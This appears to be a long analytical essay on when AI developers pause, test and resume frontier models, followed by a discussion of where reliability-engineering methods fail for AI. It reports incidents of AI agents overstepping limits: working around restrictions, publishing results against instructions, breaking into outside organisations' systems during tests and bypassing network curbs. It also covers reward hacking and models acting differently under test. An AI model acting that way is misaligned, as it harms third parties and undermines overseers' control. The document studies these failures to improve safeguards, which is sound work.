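A year later, OpenAI let some employees use a new model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a restriction blocked this model, it often looked for a way around it, while earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but it published them on a public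 website. The company quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it, so closing it didn't undo the disclosure.

The existing tests had missed this behaviour, which OpenAI discovered only because it was monitoring real use. It paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. The user can then inspect the work and let the session continue if the alarm was false.

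Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had, and the company judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is moderately good evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and the replays came from the kinds of failure that had guided the repairs, so they probably show the safeguards at their best. A few weeks without a serious incident are also limited evidence, since the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 sessions without one. The severity grades are questionable too. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, and it did nothing only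 because it timed out. An operator that grades such actions by their results will underestimate the risk.

Even so, limited access was probably better than a longer suspension. The failures had appeared only in long sessions of real work, so the company needed more such sessions to learn whether the repairs worked. It could collect that evidence at less risk with fewer users and a monitor that could interrupt the model.

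### When the tests themselves caused harm

In the calculations for the insurer, the only cost of an audit was the price of labels. That works for old claims, since checking them can't hurt anyone, but not for testing whether an AI agent can break into computers, because the test itself could do harm.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

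Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software it had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

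The search began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, as soon as it saw records suggesting internet access, and identified the three incidents the next day. In the meantime, it continued to gather evidence by reading old records, which avoided the risk of running more evaluations.

For such a test, a developer has to subtract both the price and the expected harm from the value of the information. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If each of the six did $1 million of damage, an illustrative figure, the expected harm would be about $43 a run. The benefit of each additional run usually shrinks as results accumulate, while the expected harm stays the same. Outsiders also bear most of the harm, so it doesn't appear in the developer's testing budget.

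A long halt to testing would force Anthropic to delay releases or make them with less knowledge of what a new model can do and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how testing resumed. Internal tests restarted with a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task, and alerts a person. For external tests, Anthropic asked its partners to cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation, state which targets are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen.

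Anthropic's understanding of the incidents kept changing after the halt. In a later assessment, it reported that its first search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar severity.

It also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude seemed to believe that everything was simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Closing the internet connection addresses only the operational failure. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had taken unauthorised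 actions in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

Anthropic then used simulations to study the behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. In a recreation of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company is cautious about these figures, partly because a model may act differently in a simulation.

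### Pausing a model's training

A model in training can already run programs and use tools, so its developer has to supervise it like a deployed system. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which software gives the model tasks and rewards good results. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview. It went back to a saved version from before the problem and changed the tasks. The company lost only three days of training because it caught the fault early.

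By April, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks and their surroundings) faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system and audited the existing ones. The audit found faults in over 10% of the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before returning to training. The freeze also made the audit more useful, because otherwise some environments would have changed after reviewers checked them.

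Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports checking environments carefully, but it doesn't measure the benefit of the April freeze, because the test model was trained on a concentrated set of bad tasks. Reviewers who checked environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

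*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons why OpenAI paused some training in the summer. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

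OpenAI acted on early evidence before it was conclusive. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It continued smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level only on 1 September, in its *Path to Astra* (2026).

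OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also reported encouraging results from tests based on the Hugging Face incident. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. The tests didn't measure other kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI had designed them around a failure it already knew about.

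During this period, OpenAI also adopted a rule for serious alarms. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a needless pause costs $50,000 and letting a real breach continue costs $10 million, then by the same reasoning as the retraining rule, staff should pause when the probability of a real breach is above 0.5%. They shouldn't wait until they think a breach is likely. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a half-hour limit could stop a similar run early, provided the monitor detects the problem.

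### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI's next pause came about three weeks after the restart. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

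The new incident suggests that the August requirements either didn't cover this run or weren't strict enough. It may also mean OpenAI's wider monitoring was working, because a company that monitors more activity should expect to find more violations. Comparing the number of incidents before and after the August pause therefore can't show whether the models had become safer.

By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a return to frontier training with stronger defences. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new environments and look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access.

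OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Unlike the GPT-4o update, this model had apparently failed a test of the behaviour that worried OpenAI, which could act on the result before the public had access.

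### What each company required before resuming

The triggers differed widely. Anthropic halted its cyber tests over past harm that it had only just begun to uncover, while OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model might be able to do. The conditions for resuming also differed, and some were much easier to check than others:

| What stopped | Condition for resuming | What the company published about the condition |
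|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running agent | Better monitoring and a successful replay of past failures | A description of the results, but no counts |
| Anthropic's faulty training environments | Repair and a new review of each one | The share with faults |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests | Isolation, advance checks, stated limits and live monitoring | A list of required practices |
| OpenAI's largest training run in August | New safety and security requirements | The types of safeguard, but no pass mark |
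| OpenAI's most capable models in September | Confidence in additional safeguards | Later, a description of the new defences |

Anthropic's list for outside testers is the most useful to another operator, because someone can check before a test whether the internet connection is closed, which is much easier than checking whether a company is "confident". But a system can still be unsafe after every item on the list is done, so an operator also needs to test the result. OpenAI's replay was a small test of this kind.

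OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it is working towards making this documentation a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include thresholds that block a run and alerts that can pause one automatically, but they don't cover the use of a model after training.

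The proposal would change what happens when evidence is missing. When a result is unclear, a run continues if staff need evidence of danger to pause it, but stops if they need evidence of safety to continue it. Requiring evidence of safety is the safer rule when the possible harm is large, but it can also stop useful work indefinitely if nobody knows how to produce that evidence.

Anthropic took a different approach in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that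 its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Yet that summer it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so its practice was more cautious than its policy required.

Making a pause depend on competitors can be reasonable when the danger comes from a released model, because withholding the model prevents less harm if criminals can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. When Anthropic stopped the tests in which Claude had been breaking into other organisations' systems, those break-ins stopped, no matter how far ahead Anthropic's rivals were.

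### The price of a pause

The best reason to act early is that harm often happens long before the developer can fully explain its cause. OpenAI took two days to see that the GPT-4o update was bad, and it was still working out why after the rollback. Anthropic was still revising its account of the July incidents long after it had stopped the tests. Both companies could reverse an adjustment made on a false alarm, but the people affected couldn't undo the harm.

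Pauses also take useful systems away from people. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models during a US government crackdown on the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. The head of an email security company told the outlet that access didn't necessarily need restricting yet, though more capable models might justify it later. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned that the government's action could weaken American cyber defences. Some of these critics wanted access for themselves, and their warnings don't show how many attacks defenders failed to stop. But a developer that considers only the harm a pause prevents will overlook the harm caused by losing access.

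Safeguards take computing power, staff and time even when work continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and says that its new security standards brought great cost and delays to research. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could return. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so a late release could also affect how investors valued them. Both have called for industry-wide coordination, which would reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone.

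A pause can also stop a developer from learning how to make a system safe. Researchers need to run a model to study its behaviour, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. Real use also reveals failures that tests miss, as it did with the long-running agent. These are good reasons to keep limited access where possible, but they don't justify keeping access for everyone. OpenAI learned about the agent's failures from a small group of employees, and giving the public access too would have done little to protect them.

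### Relying on the developers' own accounts

Nearly all of these facts come from the companies that made the decisions, and news reports often add little independent evidence. For example, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) is based on Anthropic's post, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) mostly summarises OpenAI's. Fortune (2026), however, reports more of the damage, including that OpenAI's models hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

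The published cases also can't show how often such failures happen. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and warned that they didn't reflect how common misalignment was across its models. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under OpenAI's new system, any employee can report an incident, but senior staff decide whether to investigate it further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

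A developer may not know about a failure in time to report it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In Anthropic's cases, the developer found out first and had to tell the victims. Neither company had monitored all of its tests as they ran, so either could have sincerely reported no incidents in a month when its agents were breaking into someone's computers.

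Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The first agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will be able to read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who will be allowed to share confidential information. METR can therefore look for evidence that Anthropic's searches missed, and ask staff what they knew when they decided to stop the tests and later to resume them.

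## Where engineering decision methods fail for learned systems

Engineers deciding whether to inspect, repair or close a bridge can often start from a measured failure rate and a formula that has worked on other bridges. An operator who applies such formulas to an AI system makes six assumptions that may be false: that people agree on what counts as a failure and on how they will use the system, that the system stays the same, that its parts fail independently, that measuring it doesn't change it, that the operator can list the possible faults and their probabilities, and that the failure rate is high enough to measure.

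Every engineering model simplifies, and a false assumption doesn't always matter. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask whether each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. When an assumption isn't, the remedy depends on what is wrong. Often the formula is sound but the operator has put a wrong number into it, such as an error rate from last year's customers, and a better number solves the problem. Sometimes the formula itself doesn't apply. For example, multiplying two failure rates to find the chance of both failures is wrong if the failures are linked, however precisely the operator has measured each rate.

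### No agreed failure and no fixed pattern of use

Reliability in the classical sense requires an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and a limited set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach the right result by unsafe means, people can ask it for almost anything, and the websites and software it works with keep changing.

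Suppose an airline's AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests. It pays the wrong amount in 30 cases, and in another 90 it pays correctly but skips the identity check. Its failure rate is 3% if only wrong payments count and 12% if skipped checks count too. If the airline would let the agent work alone at any rate below 5%, its decision depends on which definition of failure it uses, and labeling more cases won't help it choose one.

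Even a prepared test can miscount failures. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

The average error rate also depends on which cases arrive. In version B of the claims classifier, the rate is 2% for typed forms and 8% for handwritten ones. If the share of handwritten claims rises from 30% to 50%, the average rises from 3.8% to 5%. Reviewing everything then becomes cheaper than automating everything, although the classifier hasn't changed. Only an input to the calculation is wrong, and an insurer that keeps a separate error rate for each kind of form can recalculate the average. An operator can't do that for an agent whose users make kinds of requests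 that nobody has listed.

Two agents that both average 60% accuracy can behave very differently on repeated attempts. A steady agent always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 tasks, while an erratic one has a 60% chance of success on every task. If each attempts every task five times, the steady agent succeeds all five times on 60 tasks and the erratic agent on about 8. The operator can restrict the steady agent to the tasks it does well, but restricting the erratic agent wouldn't help because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

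Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times with 15 models, with random variation set to its minimum where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed it in some runs. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The study covers only two tests and one agent design for each, so it gives stronger evidence that accuracy and reliability differ than about how reliable agents are in daily use.

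Counting failures per hour causes another problem, because the count depends on the system's workload as well as its reliability. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring AI systems by their mean time between failures, a standard measure for machines, and applies its framework to status records from platforms such as OpenAI's. This measure suits outages, which have a definite start, better than wrong answers. A classifier that handles 10,000 insurance claims a month with a 2% error rate makes about 200 errors, or one every 3.6 hours. If the number of claims doubles, the time between errors halves, although the classifier is as accurate as before. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) notes that failure is hard to define in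 terms of time for many AI systems, and uses the error rate per task for those instead.

The best fix is to make a narrower claim. Before deployment, the operator can define which results and which steps count as failures, and how severe each failure is. It can then permit only the kinds of requests it has tested. The airline might let the agent issue refunds under $500 to customers who have passed the identity check, and send all other requests to staff. This gives the airline a pattern of use it can measure, but it loses much of the appeal of an agent, which is the ability to handle requests nobody planned for.

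### Every change creates a partly new system

Test results apply only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend treating each change as a repair, even a change to a prompt or to the documents a system searches. Engineers would record the new version, test it independently, and compare its failures with those of the old one. When a system updates itself by learning from experience, Pan and colleagues recommend the same steps and also having a person confirm any important change.

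Engineers' long experience with repair comes from machines such as pumps, which usually come back as good as new or no worse than they were. Mishra and colleagues describe AI systems as "better than new", because developers intend each release to outperform the last. The GPT-4o update fell far short of that intention. Pan and colleagues warn that a self-update can damage older abilities, and that a higher test score may come from exploiting a flaw in the test.

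Under engineering decision methods, an operator would retest only the parts of a system that a change affects. A bridge's drawings show which parts a new beam supports. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have no such blueprint for current AI models, whose internal structure comes from fitting them to data. A one-line change to a prompt might affect any answer, so an operator can't safely decide before testing which parts are unaffected.

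Running both versions on the same cases is a cheap way to find out how much the error rate changed. Suppose the insurer runs 2,000 recent claims through the old and new classifiers, and their decisions differ on 40. A claim has only two possible decisions, so wherever the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong. Only the 40 disagreements can change the error rate, so even without labels, the insurer knows it changed by at most 2 percentage points on these claims. Checking those 40 at $2 each costs $80 and shows the exact change, whereas labelling all 2,000 would cost $4,000. The method works poorly for free text, because two versions nearly always word their answers differently.

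Old evidence can also keep part of its value. After the insurer's first audit, the probability of the 8% error rate was 4%. Suppose each update from the vendor has a 10% chance of causing that rate. After *n* updates without a new audit, the probability is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 30% after three updates and 37% after four. Review is cheaper than automation when the probability is above one third, so the audit expires at the fourth update. An operator should therefore count updates as well as months. The calculation is the same as for drift, and its input is again doubtful because few operators know how often an update does harm.

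### Two copies of a model are not two independent checks

Engineers often make a system safer by adding a second, independent part. If each part fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). But two copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail on the same cases. If they always fail together, both still fail in 1 in 100 cases, the same rate as one copy alone.

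Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the failure rate of each check, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then:

Probability that both fail = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Joint failures in a million cases, if each check fails in 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
| 0.459 | 4,640 |
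| 0.528 | 5,330 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

The values 0.459 and 0.528 come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested 15 models on a mix of questions. The first is the average for models from different developers, and the second is the average for models from the same developer. At these values, multiplying the two models' error rates underestimates the rate of joint failures by a factor of about fifty, and buying the second model from another company helps only a little. The tested models had error rates far above 1%, so the table shows how large the underestimate can be but doesn't predict it for very accurate models.

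Suppose the insurer has a second model check every claim and sends a claim to a reviewer only if the two models disagree. The second model has the same error rate as the classifier and costs almost nothing to run. These are the costs per claim:

| True error rate | No check | Check, if failures are independent | Check, at a correlation of 0.528 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.57 | $2.00 |
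| 8% | $4.00 | $0.61 | $2.40 | $2.00 |

An insurer that assumes the failures are independent would expect to pay about 25 cents a claim on average. It would actually pay about $1.12, still much less than the $1.90 for automation without a check. Its larger mistake would be to conclude that auditing to learn the error rate is worth nothing, because with independent failures the second model would be the cheapest choice at either rate. With correlated failures, reviewing everything is 40 cents a claim cheaper than using the second model at the 8% rate, so knowing the rate is worth about $1,200 a month.

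*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models with the same developer or base architecture, and among accurate models, so this correlation may increase as models improve. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

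Measuring how often each pair of models fails together doesn't show how often all of them do. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as chance would predict. All three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none, and the figures for the pairs would be the same. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and it would be lower if some of those problems had wrong reference answers.

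The formula is wrong in this case, so more precise error rates for each model won't help. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying failure rates unless there is evidence that the failures are independent. The operator can get that evidence by labelling some cases in which the models agree. Until then, the only safe assumption is that both checks fail together as often as the better one fails, which is 1% in the first example. A different kind of check should help more than another model. It could be a rule that compares the payment with the invoice, or a person who sees the original form rather than a model's summary. Engineers worry about shared failures in physical systems too, such as a single flood stopping two pumps in the same basement.

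### Measuring a system can change it

Measuring an AI system can change the system, its surroundings or the evidence. The argument that free information can't hurt an operator who uses it well assumes that measurement leaves the system unchanged, so it doesn't always apply to AI systems.

In 2015, US regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A model can also mistake real systems for a test, as Claude apparently did in Anthropic's July incidents.

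Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and a test exposes the fault 90% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of the fault drops to about 4%. But suppose a faulty model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. A pass then lowers the probability only to 26%, and repeating the test adds little if a model that recognises it once will recognise it again. Bayes' theorem still works, but the operator needs to know how often the model recognises the test, which is hard to measure. Operators can build tests from recorded real cases and check whether ordinary errors are as common in tests as in live use. If they aren't, the other test results probably don't predict live behaviour either.

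Predictions can also change the outcomes that people use to judge them. Suppose a sepsis model raises 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The staff respond quickly and prevent 15 of these cases, so the records show only 25 correct alerts. The model looks less accurate because the staff responded well, and the hospital may switch off an alarm that works. It can avoid this by introducing the alerts in a few randomly chosen wards first and comparing how many patients develop sepsis there and in the other wards.

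A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its model predicts that 20% of the applicants it rejects would default, when the true figure is 4%. The lender can't discover this mistake from its records, however long it waits. It would have to adjust its operation to gather the evidence, for example by lending to 100 rejected applicants chosen at random. About 20 would default if the model is right and about 4 if it is wrong. At a loss of $1,000 per default, the test's expected cost is at most $20,000.

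Engineers can also spoil evidence by training on it. Suppose the insurer retrains the classifier on audited claims, then includes 60 of them in the next audit of 100. The new version has memorised the answers to those 60 but has an 8% error rate on new claims. It will make four errors or fewer, and so pass the insurer's first audit rule, about 79% of the time. If all 100 claims were new, it would pass about 9% of the time. The insurer should reserve some labels for testing only, or draw new claims for every audit.

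### Guessed probabilities and unlisted faults

Version A starts with two possible error rates and a probability for each. A bridge engineer can base such figures partly on the physics of corrosion. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) contrasts physical parts, whose wear engineers can often predict, with AI systems that keep interacting with changing data and surroundings. Zheng and colleagues, who set up a public collection of AI reliability data, report that measurements of gradual wear are common in traditional reliability work but don't yet exist for AI. An insurer that assumes a 5% chance of failure each month therefore has no equivalent of a corrosion rate to support that figure.

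A guess may still be good enough, and the insurer can check by working backwards. For each possible result of the 100-claim audit, it can calculate how low its starting probability of the 8% rate must have been for automation to be cheaper than review:

| Errors in 100 claims | Automate if the starting probability was below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 4% |

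With two errors or fewer, the insurer should automate unless it was nearly certain from the start that the classifier was bad. With four or five, sensible people could disagree, and the insurer would do better to label more claims than to argue about the starting probability.

Robust decision methods use a range of probabilities in the same way. Suppose the insurer can say only that the probability of the 8% rate is between 10% and 50%. Automation then costs between $1.30 and $2.50 a claim, and review costs $2. Neither is cheaper over the whole range, so the insurer has a reason to gather evidence. If the range were 5% to 25%, automation would cost at most $1.75 a claim, and the insurer could automate without choosing a single probability.

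The insurer can even decide without any probabilities by comparing regrets. A choice's regret is how much more it costs than the best choice for the true error rate. Automating everything has a regret of $2 a claim at the 8% rate, and reviewing everything has a regret of $1 a claim at the 2% rate. Reviewing a random two thirds of claims minimizes the largest regret, which is then about 67 cents a claim at either rate, and gives the insurer plenty of labels. But the result depends on which error rates the insurer considers. If it adds a rate of 20%, automating could have a regret of $8 a claim, and minimizing the largest regret means reviewing eight ninths of all claims. Anyone who adds a sufficiently bad possibility can push the answer close to full review.

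None of these methods covers a fault the insurer hasn't listed, such as a phrase that makes the classifier accept any claim. Bayes' theorem can only move probability between the listed error rates, and sometimes the evidence shows that the list is wrong. If an audit of 100 claims found 25 errors, the calculation would make the insurer almost certain of the 8% rate, although such a result would be extremely rare even at 8%. The insurer should then look for another explanation. A fault that only one fraudster knows about may produce no such evidence until it has cost the insurer a great deal of money.

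### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below *p* at 95% confidence, the operator needs a run so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time at a rate of *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

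Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. The insurer would need three months of claims and $60,000 for labels at $2 each. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 47,000 cases in total. These figures also depend on the independence condition. If the 30,000 claims came as 300 batches of 100 nearly identical forms, they might provide little more evidence than 300 separate claims, which would support only a failure rate below 1%.

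In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. At the two million miles a week it was covering in 2025, Waymo's fleet would need less than three years. But its software would change many times in that period, and strictly speaking, the miles driven on each version are evidence only about that version.

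The aviation target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected combining several less reliable programs, because showing that the programs fail independently would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

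Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for a second year without failing. The mathematics is sound in all these cases, and it shows that the operator would need more evidence than anyone can collect in time.

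### Deciding when nobody can test the rate

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count other evidence, such as a careful design or the record of similar systems, without inventing a complete set of starting probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to driverless cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method then finds whichever starting probabilities consistent with that belief lead to the most pessimistic conclusion.

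Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the most pessimistic case, the 90% belongs to a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst that the statement allows. The other 10% belongs to a rate just above 1 in 10,000, where a long run without failures is easiest to explain. Applying Bayes' theorem to these two rates gives the number of failure-free cases the assessor needs:

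| Starting confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 23,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure of the claim needs about a quarter of the 30,000 cases that the rule of three requires, while one who starts out 50% sure needs slightly more than 30,000. The comparison is rough, because "95%" is the probability of the claim here, while in the rule of three it describes how often the test would mislead. The reduction comes entirely from the starting confidence, which is hard to justify for a learned system with no blueprint and few comparable predecessors. Still, the method requires the assessor to state that confidence, so others can challenge it.

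Researchers have extended the method to cases where some of the other assumptions fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies evidence from before a software change to the new version, if the assessor can defend the assumption that the change was an improvement. It also mentions studies of when road testing can't establish the desired reliability, even with this method.

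It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys a system in stages and uses each stage's record to decide how much further to go. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a system that has handled 9,000 cases without a failure a 10% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000, and a 50% chance in the next 9,000. An operator that accepts a 10% risk per stage can therefore make each new stage only about a ninth as large as the number of cases already handled. Staging lets the operator stop at the first failure, while few people depend on the system, provided somebody notices the failure, but it doesn't make the system more reliable.

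If the operator can't show that failures are rare enough, it can limit how much harm each failure can do. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want research into AI models that developers can prove safe, because current models are too opaque for such guarantees.

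In the meantime, an operator can get a guarantee from controls outside the model. Suppose the insurer lets the classifier pay out at most $20,000 a day and has someone check the payments every three days. A fraudster with a phrase that gets every claim approved could then take at most $60,000 before the check, whatever the classifier's error rate. A few lines of ordinary code enforce the limit, and engineers can verify them completely. For agents, Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that a separate program, which the agent can't alter, approve every action with outside effects, and that irreversible actions stay blocked until these controls have worked in the field. Such limits apply only to harm that passes through something the operator controls. A hospital, for example, can't cap the effect of bad advice that a patient has already read.

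### What reliability engineering still offers

Despite these problems, Pan and colleagues call reliability engineering a "usable foundation" for AI, provided engineers reinterpret some of its terms. For example, "repair" may mean retraining the model, and engineers may have to measure use in miles or tool calls instead of hours.

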